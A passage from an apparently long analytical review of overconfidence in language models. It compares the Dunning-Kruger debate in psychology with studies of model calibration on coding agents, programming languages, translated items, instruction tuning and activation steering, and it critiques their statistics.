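In each pair, the weaker model was 18 to 23 points more confident than the stronger one. This gap is larger than the one Kruger and Dunning found on their logic test, where the weakest and strongest students gave almost the same estimate. The three weaker models were also slightly more confident when they were wrong.

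The pairs don't establish a rule, however. GPT-4 got 66% right, far more than GPT-3.5, but was also slightly more confident (84%). Over all 12 models, the study reports a correlation of −.40 between accuracy and confidence in correct answers, with P = .001. With only 12 data points, a correlation of that size would have a P value of about .2, so the calculation probably counts each model several times, once for each medical field. Results from the same model are not independent, so the evidence for a general tendency is weaker than the reported P value suggests.

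Confidence also varies from study to study. GPT-3.5 averaged 82% here, but its typical confidence was 100% in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, which used different medical questions. In that study, every model's typical confidence was between 90% and 100%, whether its answers were right or wrong. When models' confidence is this similar, the least accurate models will nearly always be the most overconfident.

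### Small and large models at the command line

*Blind Spots* provides a firmer test because each model attempted every task 32 times, which gives a much better estimate of its real chance of success than a single attempt does. The paper compares three models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a project. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Qwen3.5-9B has 9 billion, and Tmax-9B is a version of it trained further for command-line work.

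Before any attempt, the model read the description of the task and estimated its probability of success. The researchers asked five times and averaged the replies. There were 100 tasks in TBLite and 89 harder ones in Terminal-Bench 2.1. (The estimates below come from adding the published overconfidence to the success rate.)

| Model | TBLite: estimate / success | Overconfidence | Terminal-Bench 2.1: estimate / success | Overconfidence |
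|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | +13 points | 77% / 62% | +15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | +22 | 56% / 32% | +24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | +38 | 63% / 22% | +41 |

The Dunning-Kruger pattern appears on both benchmarks, mostly because success rates differ more between models than their estimates do. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 succeeded 31 points more often than Qwen3.5-9B but estimated its chances only 6 points higher, a responsiveness of about 0.2. On the harder benchmark, it was about 0.4 for the same two models.

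Yet when the tasks became harder, each model's estimate fell almost as much as its success rate. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate fell by 20 points from TBLite to Terminal-Bench 2.1, and its estimate fell by 17. Responsiveness, calculated as the fall in the estimate divided by the fall in the success rate, is between 0.8 and 0.9 for all three models. Their estimates seem to have reflected the greater difficulty of the second set of tasks, but taken too little account of each model's own ability.

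On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their own chance of success at 88%. GLM-5.2 solved the task in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

The small models' Brier scores, which average the squared error of each forecast, are also poor. On TBLite, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40. A model that always stated its own average success rate *p* would score *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.20 for GLM-5.2, 0.25 for Tmax-9B and 0.24 for Qwen3.5-9B. All three models would have scored better by stating their average success rate every time, though GLM-5.2 came close to that baseline.

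Further training made Tmax-9B more successful than Qwen3.5-9B without making it more confident. On TBLite, its success rate was 13 points higher and its estimate 3 points lower, so better performance accounts for most of the drop in overconfidence. Three models are also a very small sample, especially when two share a base.

The amount of overconfidence depends partly on the *harness*, the program that passes commands and their output between the model and the computer. With another harness, Qwen3.5-9B solved 25% of TBLite instead of 43%. The request for an estimate didn't mention the harness, so the model's estimate would still have been 80%, which is 55 points too high. The models' ranking by success rate depends less on the harness. GLM-5.2 succeeded most often and Qwen3.5-9B least often with all four harnesses tested.

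### The dispute about people

Psychologists have argued over the same kind of graph for more than two decades. Kruger and Dunning's explanation is that people often need the same skill to judge their work as to do it. Critics call this the *dual-burden account*. They mostly accept that weak performers overestimate themselves more, but deny that a special inability to judge their own work is needed to explain this.

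Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, explain it by two ordinary facts. (Krueger is not the Kruger of the original study.) People's estimates follow their real performance only loosely, and most people think they are better than average. Suppose students put themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and their estimate rises by 0.2 points for every point of real rank:

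estimated rank = 65 + 0.2 × (real rank − 50)

Students at the 12th percentile then put themselves at about the 57th, overestimating by 45 points, while students at the 88th put themselves at about the 73rd, underestimating by 15. The weaker students make larger errors, as in Kruger and Dunning's results, even though everyone follows the same rule. When Krueger and Mueller statistically removed either fact from their data, this asymmetry disappeared.

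If this is right, lowering people's average estimate of themselves should change who appears to judge themselves least accurately. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) describes a 2006 experiment that did this with very hard quiz questions, on which people generally ranked themselves low. The worst performers' estimates were then fairly accurate, and the best performers greatly underestimated themselves. The dual-burden account does not predict that reversal.

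Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, attribute the pattern to the ends of the scale, where errors can go mostly in one direction, as in the scale-end effect that Juslin and colleagues described. They used data from 665 students in Moscow who, halfway through a statistics exam, predicted their grade out of 100. They report an almost perfect fit from a model that gives every student the same amount of random error and keeps the predictions within the scale.

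That fit is less convincing than it seems, because the version that follows the students' average predictions most closely requires random errors with a standard deviation of about 30 points, while the students' actual errors had a standard deviation of 13. The ends of the scale probably explain some, but not all, of the pattern in these grades.

Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed tests that don't depend on sorting people into quarters. If ability improves self-judgement, less able people's self-estimates should be more scattered, or the line relating estimates to ability should bend. They found that people misjudged their intelligence by about the same amount at every level of ability.

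Hiller's (2023) *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski* objected to how the original study had converted people's self-ratings into scores. The reply, *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect*, used the conversion Hiller recommended and again found no support for the hypothesis. These results concern intelligence, which people rate as a general ability, so they are weaker evidence about grammar tests and others like them, where people judge particular answers.

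In *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, Dunning (2022) defends the original explanation and cites studies of medical residents, gun owners, chess players, novice pilots and others. McIntosh and Della Sala replied in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* that the pattern itself is a common finding. Finding it in many settings doesn't show which explanation is right, because imprecise estimates would also produce it almost everywhere.

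Only some of the statistical criticism applies to language models. Kruger and Dunning's logic test had only 20 questions, so some students were probably in the bottom quarter through bad luck, which made sensible estimates look too high. With 6,000 questions, chance typically moves a model's success rate by only about half a percentage point. The limits of the scale also can't explain why Llama 3 8B was 80% confident while getting 48% of its answers right. The criticism that does apply is that estimates were only weakly related to performance in the studies above.

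### Making the task equally hard for everyone

The dual-burden account needs evidence that weak performers are worse at judging their own success, and don't just succeed less often. The same questions are harder for a weaker performer, so more of its right answers may be lucky guesses, which can be enough to make it look worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This problem affects both the clinical results and the Atlas's finding that the weakest of its 33 models could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

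McIntosh and Della Sala describe an experiment with people that avoids it. Participants pointed at dots that flashed on a touchscreen, rated each attempt, and estimated their overall accuracy. The less accurate people overestimated themselves more and were also worse at telling their hits from their misses. The researchers then gave less accurate people larger dots and more accurate people smaller ones, until everyone hit about half. The people who had been less accurate no longer overestimated themselves more than the others, but they were still worse at telling hits from misses.

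So weaker performers can be worse judges of their own performance even if this doesn't cause the Dunning-Kruger pattern. McIntosh and Della Sala caution that the result comes from a simple task, pointing at dots, and might not hold for intellectual skills.

*Blind Spots* includes a partial equivalent for language models. All three models judged the same attempts, so none had harder material than the others. For each task, the judging model saw the commands and output from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B, but not Qwen's private reasoning. It scored each attempt from 0 to 1, and the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring attempt had succeeded.

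| How the attempt was chosen | Successful, TBLite | Successful, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% | 21.6% |
| By Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% | 35.8% |
| By Tmax-9B | 55.4% | 37.2% |
| By GLM-5.2 | 64.6% | 44.0% |
| Perfect choice | 85.0% | 56.2% |

GLM-5.2 closed 53% of the gap between random and perfect choice on TBLite, compared with 28% for Qwen3.5-9B and 31% for Tmax-9B. It was also the best at choosing among the other two models' attempts. Its lead was large on some sets of attempts (74% against 32% on its own TBLite attempts) and small on others (52% against 47% on its own Terminal-Bench 2.1 attempts).

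This is better evidence for a link between skill and judgement than any of the overconfidence figures. The results on one task look much like the dual burden. Qwen3.5-9B solved it in one of 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes, while GLM-5.2 picked out the single attempt that had worked. However, other abilities may also have contributed, because the logs can be very long and a small model may read them less well.

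Judging a finished attempt is also different from forecasting one. On that same task, Qwen3.5-9B failed to detect the mistakes in its finished work, but its forecast beforehand had been only an 18% chance of success. Kruger and Dunning's explanation is about people who look at their own answers and miss the errors. A forecast is made before there are any errors to miss, so overconfidence in forecasts needs another explanation, such as the models' inaccurate estimates of their own general ability.

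The dot experiment suggests how to test that. *Blind Spots* includes only a rough match between success rates, with Tmax-9B at 55% on TBLite and GLM-5.2 at 62% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Both models estimated their success rate at about 77%, so they were overconfident by 22 and 15 points. This difference in overconfidence comes entirely from the 7-point gap in their success rates, so we don't know how their overconfidence would compare if those rates were equal.

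A closer match would use only tasks that each model solves in about half of its attempts, so the weaker model would get easier tasks. The weaker model would then be no more overconfident than the stronger one if its overconfidence came only from a lower success rate, but it would still be more overconfident if it misjudged its own level. AUROC on those tasks would separately measure how well each model tells its successes from its failures. The researchers would need to choose the tasks using half of the attempts and measure success on the other half, because otherwise they would select some tasks on which a model had merely been lucky or unlucky.

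## Common and rare programming languages: the same test within one model

A single model can also show the Dunning-Kruger pattern, if it overrates itself most in the fields it knows least. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?*, looked for the pattern both within and between models. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Mistral 7B, multiple-choice questions on 37 programming languages. One question is about which kinds of variable begin with a dollar sign in Perl.

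Singh and colleagues report that weaker models overestimated themselves more. They also report that models were most overconfident in languages they class as rare, such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon, and were well calibrated or underconfident in Python and JavaScript.

The questions have an answer key, so answers about Ceylon, a rare language, are as easy to check as answers about Python. The main difference is how much of each language the models probably saw in training. If models misjudge themselves more in rare languages, ease of checking can't be the reason. Most of the study's statistics don't support its conclusions, but this design makes it useful for comparing fields.

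### Confidence from pairs of questions

Singh and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. The model gave a number from 0 to 1 with each answer, and in a separate prompt it picked which of two questions it was more confident of answering. The second method comes from Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*. They wanted an alternative to stated numbers because models tend to repeat the same few. In earlier work, GPT-4 gave a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers.

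The Elo system, developed for chess, turns these choices into ratings. Every question starts with 1,000 points, and the question the model prefers takes points from the other. It takes more if the current ratings made its win unlikely:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

points A takes for beating B = 400 × (1 − chance that A beats B)

Suppose a model is surer of a Python question than of a Perl question, and surer of the Perl question than of a COBOL question. The program goes through these two choices ten times:

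| | Python | Perl | COBOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Python beats Perl | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Perl beats COBOL | 1,200 | 1,104 | 696 |
| After ten passes | 1,577 | 1,007 | 416 |
| Rescaled | 1 | 0.51 | 0 |

Rescaling gives the top question a score of 1 and the bottom question a score of 0, and the rest fall in between. Singh and colleagues also used TrueSkill, a similar system that tracks how uncertain each rating is, and rescaled its ratings the same way.

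The rescaled ratings are positions in a ranking, not probabilities of being right. The model in the example would get the same three values, which average 0.50, whether it could answer all the questions or none. Singh and colleagues subtract accuracy from the average, which would make the model look underconfident by 50 points in the first case and overconfident by 50 in the second.

Strong models will therefore tend to look underconfident and weak ones overconfident, even if they all rank the questions identically. Singh and colleagues found that the models' pairwise confidence crossed their accuracy, and suggest that better models may become underconfident. The method could produce that crossing by itself. (With many questions the average need not be exactly 0.5, but it still doesn't depend on how many answers are right.)

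Shrivastava and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the ratings on how well they ranked right answers above wrong ones. By that standard, pairwise choices did better than directly stated numbers in all five models they tested. Their prompt also showed the model its own answers. When they left the answers out, GPT-4o's score fell from 87.2% to 81.9% on a measure of how accurate a model is on the answers it is surest of. The pairwise prompt in Singh and colleagues' study contains only the two questions, so the model's choice is closer to an advance estimate, while the model states its number along with its answer.

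### Correlations that contradict the claim

Singh and colleagues then correlated performance with "overestimation". In a Dunning-Kruger pattern, overestimation falls as performance rises, so the correlation should be negative. They report a positive correlation of .775 and comment that overestimation is higher where performance is higher, which is the reverse of their main claim.

In the tables, overestimation is the stated confidence minus the pairwise rating. Neither term includes accuracy, so the difference doesn't measure overconfidence. Across models, the average pairwise rating is unrelated to skill, so the positive correlation may only mean that better models stated higher confidence, which could also be true of well-calibrated models.

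Singh and colleagues also probably copied the row of results for the 37 languages into the row for the six models by mistake. Both rows give the same three correlations (.775, .640 and .592) and the same p-values. The p-value for .775 is about 0.00000002, which fits 37 data points but is impossible for six. Six models can be ranked in 720 orders, and two of those give perfect agreement or perfect reversal, so a rank correlation across six models can't have a p-value below 2/720, or about .003.

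Singh and colleagues also tested specialised models, and report the same three correlations as the baseline. The rank correlation was .921 for models trained on one language and .831 for models trained on eight, and they conclude that specialisation strengthens the effect. But this test used a different dataset with only eight languages, so a baseline identical to the 37-language result is hard to believe.

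They also found a correlation of .734 when models wrote code instead of choosing an answer, and called this effect "much weaker". If each of the eight languages in that test is one data point, the 95% interval runs from roughly .06 to .95, so .734 is indistinguishable from .775.

Singh and colleagues suggest that confidence is harder to measure when models generate code, and other evidence supports this. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) tested 17 signals of uncertainty in four open code models. Most of the signals were calculated from the probabilities the models assigned to each piece of text. For each model and benchmark, even the best signal had an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70. In one case, confidence was about the same for a faulty program that compared only neighbouring items as for a correct one that compared every pair.

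The evidence on rarity has a similar weakness. Singh and colleagues report a correlation of .797 between confidence and a language's popularity ranking on GitHub. They treat this as a sign of more overconfidence in rare languages, but the correlation doesn't involve overconfidence itself. Judging by the p-values, the three popularity rankings they used covered only about 12 to 20 of the 37 languages, and may have left out the rarest.

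### What the plots support

The plots of stated confidence against accuracy support the narrower claim that both fall from common languages to rare ones, but confidence falls less. This is the hard-easy effect, with the rarity of the programming language as the measure of difficulty.

Luck in the choice of questions can't explain much of the pattern. Twenty-five of the languages, including COBOL, had 1,000 questions each, so chance typically moves a model's accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Ceylon had only 90 questions, which raises this to about 5 points. The pattern was less clear in the smallest models, Mistral and Phi-3, whose accuracy was low overall.

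The plots don't show whether discrimination is also worse in rare languages, because Singh and colleagues don't give an AUROC for each language.

The questions also differ from language to language, and those about COBOL may be harder. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) used the same problems across languages. The best models solved all 80 in Python or JavaScript, but models solved only 0% to 11% in deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck. These figures measure accuracy, not confidence, and such languages are hard to write as well as unfamiliar.

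*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) describes newer coding agents that partly get around their unfamiliarity with a language by writing programs to generate the code they need. The performance of six agents varied far more on unfamiliar languages than on a combination of ordinary benchmarks, so an agent that judged its chances only by how familiar a language looked could be badly wrong.

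A programming language can affect a model's confidence for reasons other than its rarity. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured how predictable the code in 2,254 GitHub files was to language models. Java was highly predictable and shell scripts were not, although both are common. Languages with strict rules about data types were also more predictable than those without.

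### The same questions in 14 human languages

No one appears to have repeated Singh and colleagues' experiment, which Microsoft's publications page lists only as a preprint. The closest controlled test uses human languages. Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, gave 25 models the same items in English and 13 other languages. These were *decision models*, which assign a probability to each option instead of stating their confidence in words. The table gives the average changes from English and the responsiveness they imply:

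| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | −1.7 points | −0.9 points | 0.53 |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 0.48 |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 0.53 |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 0.64 |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 0.51 |

Confidence fell about half as much as accuracy, and overconfidence grew in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language. When Du and colleagues set a confidence threshold above which English answers were 95% accurate, Tamil answers above the same threshold were only 90% accurate.

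Weaker models were about as responsive as stronger ones. In Tamil, the eight models based on Qwen3.8 lost 15.4 points of accuracy and became 5.3 points more overconfident, while those based on Gemma 4 lost 4.0 points and became 1.5 points more overconfident. Responsiveness was 0.66 for the Qwen models and 0.63 for the Gemma models, so the Qwen models' overconfidence rose more because they lost more accuracy.

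Discrimination was also slightly worse in Tamil (AUROC 0.853) than in English (0.895). Singh and colleagues could not establish the same for programming languages.

Confidence fell as much as accuracy on reasoning tasks (1.4 points each), but only about half as much on knowledge tasks (3.3 points, compared with 6.5 for accuracy). Some of the loss in accuracy may come from the wording of the translations rather than the language, because models did better on identical items from two benchmarks when another language model had translated the text than when a person had.

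For programming, Campos, Kuschnereit and Ulges (2025) offer indirect support in *Multicalibration for LLM-based Code Generation*. They found that correcting a model's confidence separately for different groups of problems worked better than applying one correction to all. They grouped problems by complexity and length as well as programming language, so the overall improvement can't be attributed to language alone.

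### Familiarity is not feedback

Overconfidence differs between languages even though the answers are equally checkable and the model knows the standard in advance. Of the three senses of "well-defined", only feedback could therefore explain the difference. A model may get more feedback on familiar languages, but it can also read a great deal of Python without learning whether its own answers about Python were right. To separate the effects of familiarity and feedback, researchers could train a model on its marked answers in only one of two equally familiar languages.

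A familiar answer can also make overconfidence worse. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026), models' confidence stayed between 54% and 59% however well known the chosen answer was, but their accuracy fell from 45% for the least popular answers to 3% for the most popular. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models with weak knowledge of a question tend to give a familiar wrong answer with high confidence. A model might likewise answer a COBOL question with an option that would be right in Python, though Singh and colleagues didn't test this.

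Models also don't always judge themselves better on familiar material. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (2024) found that four models judged their own knowledge more accurately on less common questions.

### Three possible causes

Singh and colleagues consider three explanations for their results. The same mental mechanism might produce the Dunning-Kruger pattern in people and models, different mechanisms might produce it in each, or the pattern might be purely statistical. They recommend further work on the first two, but nothing in their results counts against the third. Confidence that follows accuracy only loosely would produce the same plots, and critics make this argument about the pattern in people. Singh and colleagues also write that the mechanisms in models "remain fundamentally distinct" from those in people, which would rule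 out the first explanation.

They do propose a useful test. If judging a skill depends on having it, training a model in that skill should improve both its performance and its self-assessment. They could have tested this with their specialised models, but they report only how performance correlates with the gap between the two confidence measures. A better test would be to train a model on COBOL and compare its AUROC before and after training, using sets of questions matched by success rate, as in the dot-pointing experiment with people.

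## What produces the patterns in models

Most of the experiments so far observe models without changing anything inside them. They show that stated confidence follows success only loosely, which could have several causes. Four come up repeatedly in the research:

| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Habit: people often write figures like 90% or 95%, and the model repeats them | High numbers appear before any training on human preferences and depend little on the question |
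| Preference training: people rate answers more highly when they sound sure, and developers train the model on those ratings | Confidence rises after this training by more than accuracy does |
| Imperfect reporting: the model has an internal signal of whether it is right, and some of it is lost when it writes a number | Internal measurements separate right from wrong answers better than the stated number, and changing the signal changes what the model does |
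| Cues: the model goes by signs such as effort or familiarity, as people do | Changing a cue moves confidence even when the chance of success stays the same |

Any of the four can produce the hard-easy effect. Suppose a model's mean confidence is 60% on tasks where it succeeds 30% of the time, 72% where it succeeds 60% of the time, and 84% where it succeeds 90% of the time. All three points lie on the line 48 + 0.4 × success rate, and each cause can generate that line:

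- The model writes 80% out of habit for six answers in ten and states the real chance for the other four. On the hardest tasks this gives 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 30 = 60.
- The model has the exact chance, but preference training has squeezed its reports into the range from 48% to 88%.
- The internal signal is right on average but noisy. Like Moore and Healy's quiz-taker, the model gives it a weight of 0.4 and gives the other 0.6 to a prior expectation of 80%.
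- The model goes by how familiar a question looks, and familiarity falls only 0.4 times as fast as the success rate.

Measuring how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones (AUROC) would rule out some explanations. Compressing the confidence scale doesn't affect AUROC because the answers keep their ranking, while habitually answering 80% creates ties and lowers it. A noisy signal also lowers AUROC, so to separate the causes, researchers have to change one of them and see whether confidence changes.

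### Before and after instruction tuning

Developers first train a language model to continue ordinary text, which produces a *base model*. They then tune it on example conversations and usually also on human preferences. If preference training causes overconfidence, base models should not be overconfident.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares the two stages in six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using MMLU questions. It measures confidence in several ways. One is the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. Another comes from Kadavath and colleagues, whose *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) was an early study of whether models can recognise their own right answers. The researcher shows the model an answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the word "true". The third is a stated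 percentage. Averaging the published results over the six models gives these calibration errors:

| Stage | Answer letters | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6 points | 10 points | 39 points |
| Tuned, without the chat format | 19 | 27 | 55 |
| Tuned, with the chat format | 22 | 29 | 61 |

Tuning made calibration worse on every measure and raised accuracy by only about 4 points. The chat format, which marks who is speaking, made calibration slightly worse still. So something in the tuning harms calibration, as the preference account predicts. But the tuned models also learned from example conversations, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences.

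Independent research supports the preference account. The same paper cites Leng and colleagues (2025), who found that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training, often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, likewise suggest that language models rarely express doubt because the people who rate their answers dislike it.

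The top row of the table is evidence against preferences being the only cause, because the base models' stated percentages were already 39 points off. For the last two measures, the model rated all four options of each question separately, and only one of the four is right. Underconfidence can therefore account for at most 25 of the 39 points, and the rest must be overconfidence. The same base models did much better when researchers read the probability they assigned to "true", so the errors came largely from having to state confidence as a number.

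The pattern is clearer in another base model, Qwen2.5-7B. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) asked it for answers and its confidence in them. It got 40% right on one set of questions and averaged 53% on six others, with calibration errors of 53 and 40 points. These errors are what we would expect if the model reported about 93% confidence nearly every time.

Damani and colleagues then trained this model by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many answers and a program rewards the successful ones. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy on the first set rose to 63%, with a calibration error of 37 points. On the other six sets, accuracy was 54% and the error was 46 points. Each pair of numbers adds up to 100, and AUROC was 0.50, so the trained model must have said something very close to 100% every time. This training used no human preferences,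 so rewarding correct answers was enough to remove what little doubt the model had expressed.

In LifeEval, the models sold as reasoning models had the smallest hard-easy effects, even though developers commonly train such models with rewards for correct answers. This doesn't contradict the result from Damani and colleagues, because they used one small model and commercial models also go through other training. But together the two results rule out any simple claim that training a model to reason makes its confidence better or worse.

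### The same answer under another name

Another intervention leaves the model unchanged and varies who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* puts the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asks the model how likely the answer is to be correct. The table shows how much higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. The verbal scale has seven steps from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers.

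| Questions | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Verbal scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | +15.8 points | +18.1 | +26.8 |
| MMLU, free answers | +7.5 | +16.5 | +19.6 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | +19.5 | +10.1 | +13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | +9.4 | +8.0 | +10.9 |
| MMLU, multiple choice, GPT-5.2 only | +7.6 | +11.2 | +22.2 |

Every row except the last is an average over the six open models. For individual models, the effect on the multiple-choice questions ranges from 1.5 points for Llama 70B's stated percentages to 46 points for Qwen 30B on the verbal scale.

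The effect also occurs in arithmetic, though not in every model. Llama 8B's stated percentages rose by 30 points on the word problems, even though anyone can check the answers by redoing the sum. The percentages from the two largest Qwen and Gemma models changed by less than 2 points, perhaps because these models were almost certain of the answers regardless of who gave them.

Three of the four candidate causes don't predict this result. If the model's confidence came from a habitual number or from a signal of whether the answer is correct, it should be the same whoever gave the answer. Training to please people might even produce the opposite result, since models often defer to what a user says. The remaining candidate is some kind of cue, either the answer's place in the conversation or the wording of the question. The researchers changed both, asking about "your answer" in one case and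 "the answer" in the other, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

The paper calls the effect an ownership bias and suggests that the model trusts an answer because it assumes it would have said something else if it were unsure. That assumption is reasonable in ordinary use, since these models chose the right option 58% to 83% of the time with the chat format, compared with 25% for random guessing. In the multiple-choice test, however, the researchers placed all four options in the model's turn, one after another, so at least three of them were answers it would not have chosen. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a reasonable inference from the false premise that the model had chosen the answer itself.

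The design also makes the paper's proposed remedy, presenting the model's answer as if the user had given it, look more effective than it is. When three quarters of the answers are wrong, anything that lowers confidence improves calibration. The same remedy could make a model that is usually right underconfident. But it probably has some real value, because it also reduced the calibration error of stated percentages by about 15 points on the free-answer questions and 8 points on the arithmetic questions, neither of which has a list of wrong options.

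The model was overconfident even in answers attributed to the user. Exactly one of the four options is right, so a consistent model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, the average total was 135% to 243% for the user's answers and 198% to 315% for the model's own. So at least part of the overconfidence doesn't depend on the model judging itself.

### Turning the internal signal up and down

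If a model has an internal signal of confidence, changing that signal should change what it does. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The models first had to answer every question. In a second round, they could also decline to answer by choosing a fifth option.

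GPT-4o declined to answer 57% of the questions in the second round. Its confidence in the first round, taken from the probability of the chosen option, predicted which questions it declined. When confidence was 10 points higher, the chance of declining was about 12 points lower. The question's general difficulty was a much weaker predictor. The model had no option to decline in the first round, so the confidence measure can't simply be a record of the later decision.

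The intervention requires access to a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text, so the researchers used Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which Gemma strongly preferred answering to declining and 25 on which it barely did. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly. They subtracted the second group's average activations from the first group's, then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 new questions.

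Without interference, Gemma declined 28% of the questions. It declined 66.5% with the strongest push towards doubt and 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence. Kumaran and colleagues calculated that 67% of the effect came from confidence shifting from declining to the four answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma turned confidence into a decision.

The swing in behaviour is large and real, but the 67% is weak evidence about confidence. Gemma always picks the option with the highest probability, so it declines exactly when option 5 has a higher probability than any of the other four. The calculation measures the shift in confidence as the change in the gap between those same probabilities. This is nearly a second measurement of the outcome, so one would expect it to account for most of the effect. The steering direction has a similar weakness, because it comes from contrasting a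 preference for answering with a preference for declining. A direction taken from the first round, where the model could not decline, would have been a harder test.

The results also suggest that the signal holds little information about correctness. At the most doubtful setting, Gemma answered a third of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. At the most confident setting, it answered 93% and got 53.7% right. If steering changed only which questions Gemma answered, it got about 51% of the extra ones right, not much worse than its accuracy at the most doubtful setting. When the researchers tried to predict correctness from Gemma's activations just before it answered, AUROC was 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 from its answer probabilities. On these questions, at least, they found no evidence that Gemma had better information about its own correctness that it failed to report.

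Stated confidence was partly separate from the answer probabilities. The correlation between the two was only about .3 to .4, and stated confidence was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Yet in all four models tested, each measure predicted whether a model would decline to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the other. This suggests that stated confidence is connected to a model's behaviour, though it may still be a poor guide to whether the model will succeed.

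In a final round, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given threshold. GPT-4o was far more cautious than instructed. When its confidence was 80%, it declined half the time at a threshold of only 46%. Barkan and colleagues' contractors also turned down work that their stated probabilities should have led them to accept. How a model uses its confidence evidently varies, partly with the wording of the instructions. The wording that worked for GPT-4o had almost no effect on Gemma at most thresholds, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept the most effective one.

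### What the written number leaves out

Mathematics and code provide better evidence that a signal gets lost when models report their confidence. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that the confidence scores Qwen3-8B writes fall on a handful of values, so right and wrong answers often share the same score. But before the model writes a score, it gives a probability to each possible digit. One answer might have a 90% chance of getting "0.9" and a 10% chance of "0.5", while another might have an even chance of each. The model can write 0.9 for both, but their average scores are 0.86 and 0.70.

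Using the average instead of the written number raised AUROC from 0.64 to 0.77 in mathematics and from 0.69 to 0.78 in code, without further training. Calibration barely improved, and the error in mathematics was still 44 points. So the digits contained information about which answers were right, and writing a single number lost some of it. That loss doesn't explain why the numbers were so high.

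Fan and colleagues also attached a small separate predictor to a model trained only to give correct answers. The predictor forecast success in mathematics with an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for the model's stated confidence in the matching run. Unlike the model's confidence reports, the predictor was trained on answers marked right or wrong, so it may have learned which problems are hard rather than detected a judgement the model had already made.

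### Asking about effort

People often judge how well they are doing from signs such as how much effort a task takes. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had models rate effort and ability from 1 to 10, usually after finishing the task. They also asked about understanding, pleasantness, self-esteem and relevance to the model's goals. The best single rating had an AUROC 7 to 10 points higher than confidence did, depending on the kind of model and the difficulty of the tasks. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates the gain, but effort and ability ranked highest too regularly for this to explain the whole gain. The ratings for pleasantness, self-esteem and goals added little.

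If effort is a cue to success, it should help more with reasoning than with recall, and it did. A long derivation has many steps where a model can make a mistake, but if a model doesn't know a date, working harder won't help.

The ratings were also somewhat useful before a task was attempted. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to attempt every hard task, it got 28% right. When it could decline tasks after considering its confidence, it got 35% of the ones it attempted right. When it considered effort instead, it got 39% right. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 53% whatever it considered, because it hardly ever declined.

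Two findings suggest that models don't rate effort only by how closely a question resembles problems described as hard in their training text. Larger models reported less effort than smaller ones on the same tasks, so the ratings depend on the model as well as the question. Reported effort also still predicted failure after the researchers controlled for the length of the text and an outside rating of difficulty. These findings don't show whether the models monitor their own work at all.

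Effort ratings, too, were less optimistic than confidence ratings, but that comparison is less informative because no particular effort rating corresponds to a 70% chance of success. The result therefore depends on how one converts ratings to probabilities. It is still consistent with the habit account. People tend to use high numbers when they write about their confidence but have no such convention for effort, so a question about effort may not prompt the habitual answer.

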